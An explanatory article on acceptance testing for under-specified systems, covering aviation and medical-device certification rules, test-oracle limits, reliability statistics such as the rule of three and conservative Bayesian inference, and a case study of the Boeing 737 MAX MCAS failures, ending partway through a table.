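# Acceptance testing for systems whose intended function is under-specified

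## Intended function and what an acceptance test checks

An acceptance test determines whether a system may enter service. Aviation and medicine both depend on such tests. A manufacturer declares what its product is for, gathers evidence that the product does this safely, and submits the evidence to a regulator, who approves or refuses the product. The procedure works best when somebody can write down in full what the product should do, which nobody can do for some software. Such software is under-specified, meaning that the written description of its behaviour leaves open or gets wrong what it should do in situations it will encounter.

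An altitude alerter, which warns pilots when the aircraft nears or strays from the altitude they have selected, is an easy case. An engineer might specify its behaviour in three rules: sound a tone when the aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of the selected altitude, sound another if it then drifts more than 300 feet away, and otherwise stay silent. These rules cover every case, so a tester can derive tests directly from them, such as checking the alerter at 1,001, 1,000 and 999 feet from the selected altitude.

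Pilots recognise a runway without effort, but no one can write the rule they follow. This makes it hard to specify a system that must find a runway in a camera image. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey by engineers at Airbus and researchers in Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude that neither text nor modelling can define every way a runway may look, given changes in weather and light and the sensor's biases. Developers therefore train a program on millions of images, "betting", as the survey puts it, that the data will fill in what the requirements leave out.

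### How aircraft equipment gains approval

In aviation, a system's intended function is the declaration of what it does on the aircraft, and regulators judge the system against it. The American rules on this for large passenger aeroplanes are in two sections of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. It also required all equipment to function properly once installed, until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) removed that clause in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Section 25.1309 now requires equipment to "perform as intended" under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions if the rules require that equipment or if its malfunction would reduce safety. Other equipment, such as passenger entertainment, only has to do no harm, and the FAA can approve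 it even if it may not perform as intended.

Section 25.1309 then limits how often each possible failure may occur, according to its severity. The FAA's advisory circular on the section, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives numbers for the legal terms. The last column below adds the matching software levels listed in *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
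|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
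| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The average is the expected number of occurrences over the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their total flight hours. A rate of one in a billion per hour means, in practice, that nobody expects the condition to occur. A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Designers usually reach the one-in-a-billion figure by combining independent failures. For example, if a hidden fault in a backup is present one time in a thousand, and the main unit fails once in a million flight hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. The FAA treats such calculations as support for engineering judgement, and warns that meeting the numerical target is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

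These probabilities suit parts that break, but software does not wear out. When it misbehaves, the cause is usually a mistake somebody made while writing the requirements, the design or the code. The FAA calls such a mistake an error and distinguishes it from a failure, though an error may cause a failure. Engineers once found errors by testing a system exhaustively. The circular accepts that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may instead use development assurance, a planned, disciplined process meant to find and correct errors before the system flies. The process is stricter when the possible failure is worse. A catastrophic classification therefore requires a program's developer to do more of this work, but it does not require anyone to measure whether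 the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

### From requirement to code to test

For software, the discipline is usually DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011 together with a European equivalent, ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one.

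DO-178C requires developers to be able to trace system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, source code, the executable program and tests, and back again. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. For the alerter, the system requirement might be to warn the crew before they reach the selected altitude. The high-level requirement would then set the distance at 1,000 feet, the low-level requirement would name the variables and the comparison, the code would perform the comparison, and the tests would check values on either side of 1,000 feet. A trace records only that a requirement justifies a piece of code. It does not prove that the code is correct, as *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. A team could in principle add all its traces at the end of a project, though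 the paper advises against it.

The standard is unusual because it requires following the chain backwards, from code to requirements. Suppose a reviewer finds a line in the alerter's code that silences the tone when the landing gear is down. The line may be sensible, since a crew about to land has no use for the tone. But if no requirement mentions it, nobody has decided that the alerter should behave this way or assessed the consequences. DO-178C calls such a line extraneous code. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard's last revision, explains that the term extends the older notion of dead code, which can never run, to any code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. Developers should remove it. They may leave it in the source only if they show that it is absent from the executable program and that procedures will keep it out of later releases.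 Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, stresses that certifiers treat such code as a finding even when it works correctly.

Testers measure coverage by running the tests written from the requirements and recording which parts of the program they reach. At Level C, the tests must reach every statement. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must show that each condition inside a decision can independently change its outcome. If the tests never reach a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

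None of this applies to a trained neural network, which computes its output from many numerical weights. A learning algorithm sets the weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) states that the traceability objectives are "not achievable" for such a model. However, the paper treats the trained model as a set of low-level requirements. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so the missing traces do not violate the standard. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it explains nothing about the model. It is available because a Level D failure has only minor effects, so a system whose errors could kill people needs a different argument.

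### How medical devices gain approval

The medical counterpart of intended function is intended use, which is the purpose the manufacturer claims for the product, including the patients, users and setting. This claim determines what evidence the product needs. For example, a program sold to move suspected brain bleeds to the top of a radiologist's reading list would need far stronger evidence if the same code were sold to read scans without a radiologist.

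In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes to market for medical devices. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and leave the new device as safe and effective as the old one. A device of low to moderate risk with no such predecessor can go through De Novo classification. Granting the request creates a new device type, often with special controls that specify the evidence required for devices of that type, and later manufacturers can claim equivalence to the first device. Devices in the highest risk class need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness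 using its own evidence, usually from clinical trials. Under 510(k), an earlier device can supply the acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as a pass, but the manufacturer and the FDA have to work it out for the first device of its kind.

A rule about how manufacturers design things underlies all three routes. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, replacing the agency's own text on design controls. The change did not affect the three routes, and it kept a distinction central to the older text, between design verification and design validation. Verification checks whether the finished design meets the requirements the engineers started from. Validation checks whether the product can serve its intended use, which the manufacturer must show with representative units of the product and, where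 the law requires it, clinical evidence. A device can pass verification and fail validation. For example, an infusion pump may deliver exactly the dose a nurse enters but have a keypad on which tired nurses enter ten times the correct dose.

Two further standards supply the safety analysis. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to document the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate the severity and probability of harm from each. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and there is no general figure like aviation's one in a billion. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle and assigns software to class A, B or C according to whether a failure could cause no injury, a non-serious injury, or serious injury or death. The manufacturer must assume that the software will fail when assigning the class. The standard expressly excludes validation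 of the finished device, so software can comply fully with IEC 62304 without anyone having shown that it helps a patient.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Aviation has a compact vocabulary for the gap between meeting requirements and meeting needs. It came out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, whose members set out to reduce the many objectives in existing standards to a few properties sufficient for approval. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, gives the resulting three:

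- Intent: the defined intended behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: what the developers built, called the implementation, must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" in all operating conditions that can be foreseen.
- Innocuity: if the defined intended behaviour does not call for some part of the implementation, that part must have "no unacceptable impact".

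Desired behaviour is what the people who need the system want it to do. Defined intended behaviour is the written record of this, and engineers derive the tests from it. An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment. The three properties are not official guidance, and Holloway states that no one has conclusively shown that they are sufficient.

For a situation x, let D(x) be the desired behaviour, R(x) the behaviour the record prescribes, and I(x) what the implementation does. A test derived from the requirements checks Correctness by picking some x and comparing I(x) with R(x). It does not check Intent, which concerns whether R agrees with D, because it does not use D. If the program follows the record everywhere, every such test will pass, even if the record differs greatly from what people need. No one can derive a test for a situation that the record does not cover.

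The alerter can fail in this way. An aircraft climbing at 6,000 feet a minute covers the last 1,000 feet in ten seconds. If its crew needs fifteen seconds to level off safely, the 1,000-foot figure in the record is too low. The software will still sound the tone at 1,000 feet and pass every test of that threshold, but it would fail if a programmer noticed the problem and changed the threshold to 1,500 feet.

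Finding a failure of Intent requires evidence from outside the record, such as a pilot's review of the requirements, a simulator session, a flight test or a clinical trial. Both sectors seek such evidence. The FAA expects applicants not only to verify that the design meets its requirements but also to validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and medical validation has the same purpose. But there is no settled method for deciding how much evidence is enough. The group behind the Overarching Properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for evaluators to tell whether a product has them. Case studies completed in 2018 revealed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group turned instead to requiring an explicit argument for each product.

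Holloway's text also assumes that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behaviour, an assumption that applicants must state but need not justify. Its definition of desired behaviour covers only needs that stakeholders have expressed, so an applicant could show Intent on paper while missing a need that nobody thought of or could put into words. The assumption is reasonable for the alerter but doubtful for the runway detector, since pilots can recognise a runway but cannot say how they do it.

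*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists published attempts to apply the properties. In one, analysts assessed a small neural network that judges the health of the battery in an aircraft recorder's backup power supply. They established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data represented the conditions the battery would meet. Analysts can therefore show that a learned component is harmless before they can show that it is right. This may contribute a lot to approval for a component with little authority, but would not help a system whose whole value lies in being right.

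### Four sources of under-specification

The simplest source of under-specification is a requirement that somebody omitted or got wrong. The correct behaviour could have been written down, and an engineer can fix the specification with a sentence once someone notices the mistake. But it is hard to notice because the tests contain the same mistake. The best-known example is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

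Behaviour learned from examples raises a different difficulty, because adding a sentence to the record of intended function would not complete it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a largely industrial working group, that instructions determine behaviour in classical software, whereas data determine it in learned software. A set of labelled images fixes R(x) only for the images it contains. Training supplies an answer for every other image, and the developers did not choose that answer. Vidot and colleagues conclude that part of the work moves from writing requirements to describing the conditions of use and showing that the images represent them. They add that poor labels, biased data or an inadequate learning process can introduce unintended behaviour that the usual activities neither prevent nor measure.

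Zietsman attributes the problem to non-determinism, the possibility that the same input yields different outputs. That explanation fits a language model that picks its words partly by chance, but it fits the runway detector badly. Once engineers freeze the weights, the detector can give the same answer to the same image every time, yet it remains under-specified because no one has stated which answers are right.

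In other systems, the designers write an objective and a computer works out the behaviour that scores best against it. They might assign a heavy penalty to a collision and a light one to a needless alarm, then have an optimisation program compute when to sound the alarm. Designers developed ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, this way. Even when the objective is exact, engineers may be unable to say, without running the program, what the system will do in a given encounter. A test against the objective can confirm that the computer optimised properly, but not that the penalties reflect what pilots and passengers want, which is a question of Intent.

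The last source is a task left to the user. A general-purpose model is an AI model built to perform many different tasks, with no single declared use. The user supplies the function with each request, after the acceptance test is over. Developers write instructions that govern such systems in service, but Zietsman observes that these can direct an AI agent without defining what a finished job looks like, how anyone will verify the output, or what the agent may refuse. An alerter whose specification had those gaps would not reach the testing stage. These sources can combine. An assistant built on a general-purpose model learned its behaviour from examples, and its developers may have tuned it towards an objective before any user gave it a task.

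### The test oracle problem

Even with the right situations to test, a tester needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. This is called a test oracle, and it can be a rule, a reference answer or a panel of experts. The alerter's requirement also serves as its oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist then at New York University, called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they did not have, others because they produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker added the case of a tester who misunderstands the problem and so compares the output with the wrong specification, which is a failure of Intent in the test itself.

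One remedy she discussed is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently to the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because both followed the same faulty requirement.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman, McMinn and colleagues (2015), groups ways of judging whether a program behaved correctly by where the judgement comes from. It can come from a formal specification, or testers can derive it from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between two runs. Some behaviour, such as a crash, is wrong in almost any program, so testers can recognise it without a specification. When none of these methods is available, a person has to check the output.

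One such substitute for the runway detector is to shift the camera image ten pixels to the left and check that the reported runway position also moves ten pixels to the left. A tester can do this on any number of images without knowing where the runway is. But a detector that always places the runway thirty pixels too far to the right will pass. To catch that fault, people have to mark the runway's true position in each image and decide how many pixels of error are acceptable for a landing.

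Testing a diagnostic device requires the same kind of human work. The oracle is a reference standard, the best available determination of whether the patient has the disease, and it may rest on the votes of specialists who read the same scan differently. A general-purpose assistant may not have even a reference standard. If a user asks it to draft a difficult letter to a landlord, there is no correct letter to compare the draft with, and two careful readers may disagree about whether the draft is good.

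## How much a passed test can show

Even a tester with a perfect oracle can run only a limited number of cases, and a system that passes them all may fail on the next one. A long run of tests without failures does put an upper bound on the system's plausible failure rate. That bound is low enough to be useful for modest reliability targets, but far too high to show that a system meets the strictest targets in aviation.

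### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that a system fails on a single use, and suppose it passes n independent trials in a row. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero.

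The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system is within the bound.

The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a method that uses language models to translate engineers' descriptions into a formal modelling language. The method succeeded in all 604 test cases, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.5%, and this limit applies only to the mixture of prompts and models tested. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a control policy learned by trial and error fails less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the requirement to 77 runs, and the number rises steeply as the observed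 failure rate approaches the permitted one.

### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of trials, and showing that the failure rate is no higher than λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. The FAA's figure for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to show. That is about 342,000 years for a single unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running side by side.

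In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a practical way to measure that reliability and found none. Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If it acts once a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing may be enough. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and checking each output often takes longer than producing it. Extrapolating from the rate at which bugs appear as programmers fix them doesn't help much either. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the last bug that had to be fixed would take 340,000 years to appear.

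Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level aviation needs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than they would be under independence, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

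Testing redundant parts separately gains nothing over testing the whole system unless the parts fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites a bound that shows this. If two units back each other up and each passes 1,000 tests, the bound on joint failure is 3/2,000, the same as for 2,000 tests of the whole system. If the units failed independently, the bound would be about two in a million.

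Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the failure rate itself as uncertain and update an observer's beliefs about it. Their observer starts with no preference among the possible rates. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). At a given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the observer's belief gives:

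P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for that long again. If it has run for 1,000 hours, it has about one chance in a thousand of running for a million.

An observer who already trusts the system will come away with a higher estimate of its reliability than one who doesn't, but mostly because of that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 1,000 hours without failure justify believing the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours only if the observer put that chance at 46% before the test.

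This is why aviation relies on development assurance for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation guidelines of the time, whose drafters had examined ways of estimating the probability of software errors and found none that gave results "in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Under British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability.

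### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the oracle is correct, and testers draw cases from the same distribution that the system will face in use.

Independence fails easily with recorded data. Suppose engineers test the runway detector on 3,000 video frames without a failure, which suggests an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the frames come from only ten approaches, and a detector that fails on one frame of an approach tends to fail on them all, the engineers have in effect run ten trials, and the bound rises to 26%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre, because the monitor's successive decisions concern nearly the same scene.

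An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the bound, to 6/n. If the oracle misses every failure of one kind, perhaps because the testers share the designers' mistaken idea of correct behaviour, no number of trials can limit how often that kind of failure occurs. Even afterwards, it can be hard to determine whether the system behaved correctly. If the car monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and their answer depends on the model they use. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the resulting labels are correct.

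The mix of cases matters just as much. Suppose the runway detector fails on 5% of foggy images and on no others. If 1% of the test images show fog, the detector has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, which would support a bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. At an airline for which 30% of approaches are foggy, it will fail on 1.5% of images. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

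### A thousand types of task

The number of tests needed grows with the number of tasks a system performs. If a system handles 1,000 types of task and must fail less than once in 1,000 uses on each, the rule of three requires about 3,000 tests without a failure for each type, or three million in all. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, the judging alone takes 250,000 hours.

Even then, each type has a one-in-twenty chance of passing wrongly. If all 1,000 types failed on average once in 1,000 uses, about 50 would still pass. To keep the chance of any wrong pass to 5%, testers would need about 9,900 clean tests for each type, or nearly ten million altogether.

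It is much cheaper to draw 3,000 cases at random from everything users ask for. If all are clean, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But the overall rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀p₁₀₀₀

Here wᵢ is the share of use that falls to type i, and pᵢ is the probability of failure on that type. A type that makes up 0.1% of use and fails every time adds only 0.1% to the total. If the other types almost never fail, the overall rate stays near 0.1%, and the system would meet a criterion that allows 0.2% failures even though it fails everyone who needs that one task. A random sample may also include few or no cases of a given type. With 1,000 equally common types, 3,000 random cases contain three of each on average, and about 50 types are not tested at all.

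Testers could use fewer cases if success on one type of case were good evidence of success on another. That may be true when both types depend on the same skill, but this is an assumption that test results for one type alone cannot establish.

### Prior confidence from the design

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from verifying parts of it or building similar systems. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the details they assumed.

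Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs an assessor can defend. For example, the assessor may be 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than some design target ε. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that belief and reports the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the result for n clean trials, where b is the bound the assessor wants to show and θ is the prior confidence:

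confidence that p ≤ b is at least θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The worst case puts all the confidence exactly at the target and all the doubt just above the bound, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. If the prior confidence is only 10%, 476 million are needed. The lower requirement therefore depends on evidence for the 90% confidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. However many miles the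 car drives without a fatality, this prior belief alone cannot support a claim that it is more than a hundred times safer than a human driver.

Conservative assumptions can increase the amount of testing required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared conservative priors with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify a 99% probability of handling the next 46 correctly. Conservative priors that kept only part of the uniform prior's information required between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands. For some sets of beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

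Their 2026 paper on the car monitor adds that poor records can make a cautious assessor too optimistic. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor believes only that the total error rate cannot be zero. A good monitor might then make errors of just one type. If the log shows one error of the other type, the worst-case calculation rules out a good monitor, and the assessor's confidence falls to zero permanently. But if the log records the failure without its type, the assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough correct decisions. The remedy is to gather evidence beforehand of how low the rate of each type of error can realistically go.

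*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against deliberate caution in general, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, a hospital that compares operations by their 95% bounds may reject a safe new operation only because few patients have had it. This objection is strong when a number will be used in a further decision, because caution about one option can favour a worse one. It is weaker when a regulator only has to decide whether there is enough evidence for a single product.

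Mathematical proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that analysts have proved correct except on a region that receives a fraction w of its inputs. Testers then need to sample only that region, which multiplies the number of runs by w. If w is one in a thousand, the three billion runs needed for a one-in-a-billion target become three million. But such a proof needs a formal description of correct behaviour, which the runway detector lacks.

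### Service history

A product already in use gathers far more hours than any test programme, all of them in real use, but its record is hard to apply to a new place or a new version. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the whole record applies there too. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the car meets its design target in the second city.

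The same calculation applies when a developer retrains the software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm this could cause has no upper limit. A service record therefore supports a new version only as far as somebody can show that the change did not make the software worse.

### Simulating dangerous cases

Most hours of use are uneventful, so testers can save time by simulating the dangerous ones. Suppose a hazardous encounter happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and the system must fail no more than once in a billion hours. It may then fail in at most one such encounter in 10,000, and 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure can show that it meets this limit. This saves a great deal of testing, but the result holds only if the estimated frequency of encounters is right, the simulator is accurate, and failures outside these encounters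 are negligible. Designers of collision-avoidance systems rely heavily on such simulations.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) examined the testing of self-driving cars, where companies favour chosen scenarios over random driving. They assumed a single fault that testers remove once they find it. Chosen scenarios find the fault sooner if it appears only in a type of scenario that is rare on the road, but random driving does better if that type is common, because the chosen scenarios spread the tests over many types that never fail. Searching for difficult cases can also find bugs that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and fixing those barely changes the risk.

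They also propose checking the simulator by comparing its failure rate with that of a sample of real driving. In their worked example, the car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). These results don't show with 95% confidence that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other, so the engineers have to improve the simulator. Near misses are frequent enough for this comparison, but fatal crashes are too rare. A small sample of real driving will usually contain none, so the comparison will usually fail to expose a simulator that wrongly predicts none.

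## Boeing 737 MAX: tests passed against an incomplete description

Testers can also choose the wrong test cases because their description of the system is incomplete. That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

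### How the function grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing found early on that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS counteracted this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first intended it for high-speed turns that a pilot keeps tightening, which airline crews rarely fly but regulators test. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS also had a commercial purpose, which was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

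Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Slower airflow exerts less force on the stabiliser, so MCAS had to move it further. The original design allowed a movement of 0.6°, while the revised one allowed up to 2.5° at low speed and 0.65° at high speed. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2° nose-down, so two full activations at low speed would take it to the limit if nobody reversed them. At MCAS's rate of 0.27° per second, a full low-speed activation lasted about nine seconds.

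MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later.

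### The failure Boeing simulated

Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS in a motion simulator in late 2012. It classified unintended activation in normal flight as major, a class of hazard permitted about once per 100,000 flight hours. As KNKT points out, Boeing's process required a detailed analysis of component failures only for the two more severe classes. Boeing therefore did not have to do the analysis most likely to expose MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

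For manoeuvres outside normal flying, Boeing rated the same failure hazardous, which lowers the permitted rate to one in ten million. Boeing met this limit by multiplying the probability of the failure by the probability of being in such a manoeuvre, which it put at one in a thousand. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could pass on that basis, so it could be less reliable under the more severe rating than under the milder one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, objected to this step in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its members thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a reliability target.

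The sensors were fairly reliable. KNKT reports 25 stall warnings, false or genuine, during or soon after take-off in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, most due to sensor failures. That is about one per ten million hours, well within the limit for a major condition and close to the limit for a hazardous one. KNKT argues that a hazardous rating should still have led Boeing to use two sensors, but its estimate of the MAX fleet's failure rate, one per million sensor-hours, is based on a single event. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, whatever its failure rate.

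To create the fault in the simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavy. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to unintended activation, "regardless of underlying cause". This simplification would have been reasonable if the cause had no other effects, but the aircraft also used the angle of attack to warn of a stall and to correct its airspeed and altitude readings. In the aircraft, a false value therefore set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column, and brought up messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but neither happened in the simulator.

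Boeing also had to assume how fast pilots would react. KNKT gives the assumed time as three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives four, one to recognise the problem and three to act. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1°. The review panel traced these numbers to FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and found no study that supported them. The three-second figure appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

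A related test had a similar weakness. The rules require an aircraft to remain controllable after the stabiliser has run for three seconds from its proper position. Boeing tested this at the speed of the pilots' electric trim, 0.2° per second, which moves the stabiliser 0.6°. MCAS would have moved it 0.81° in the same time.

When Boeing increased MCAS's authority in 2016, it reviewed the hazard ratings and left them unchanged. KNKT's report is inconsistent about what the review involved. One passage says pilots tried the low-speed maximum in the simulator and rated it minor, while another says the simulations never went beyond 0.6°. In either case, Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor or repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement before the next.

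### What the crews did

The Lion Air aircraft's left sensor read about 21° too high. It had given the same false reading on the previous flight, whose crew went through 12 activations in 3 minutes 40 seconds before finding the remedy, a pair of switches that cut off the electric trim. That crew landed safely. The next crew faced more than 20 activations. The captain reversed most of them, then handed control to the first officer, who did not fully reverse the later ones.

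On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right. The crew discussed the cut-off switches and appear to have used them, but by then the aircraft was well out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. From the flight data, they appear to have restored electric power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then activated again.

Boeing's hazard assessment rested on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB lists. They fared badly on the three flights.

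| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The crew who survived needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to identify the remedy |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The force on the Lion Air column reached 103 pounds, against a limit of 75 for brief use |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | The Lion Air first officer and, at first, the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
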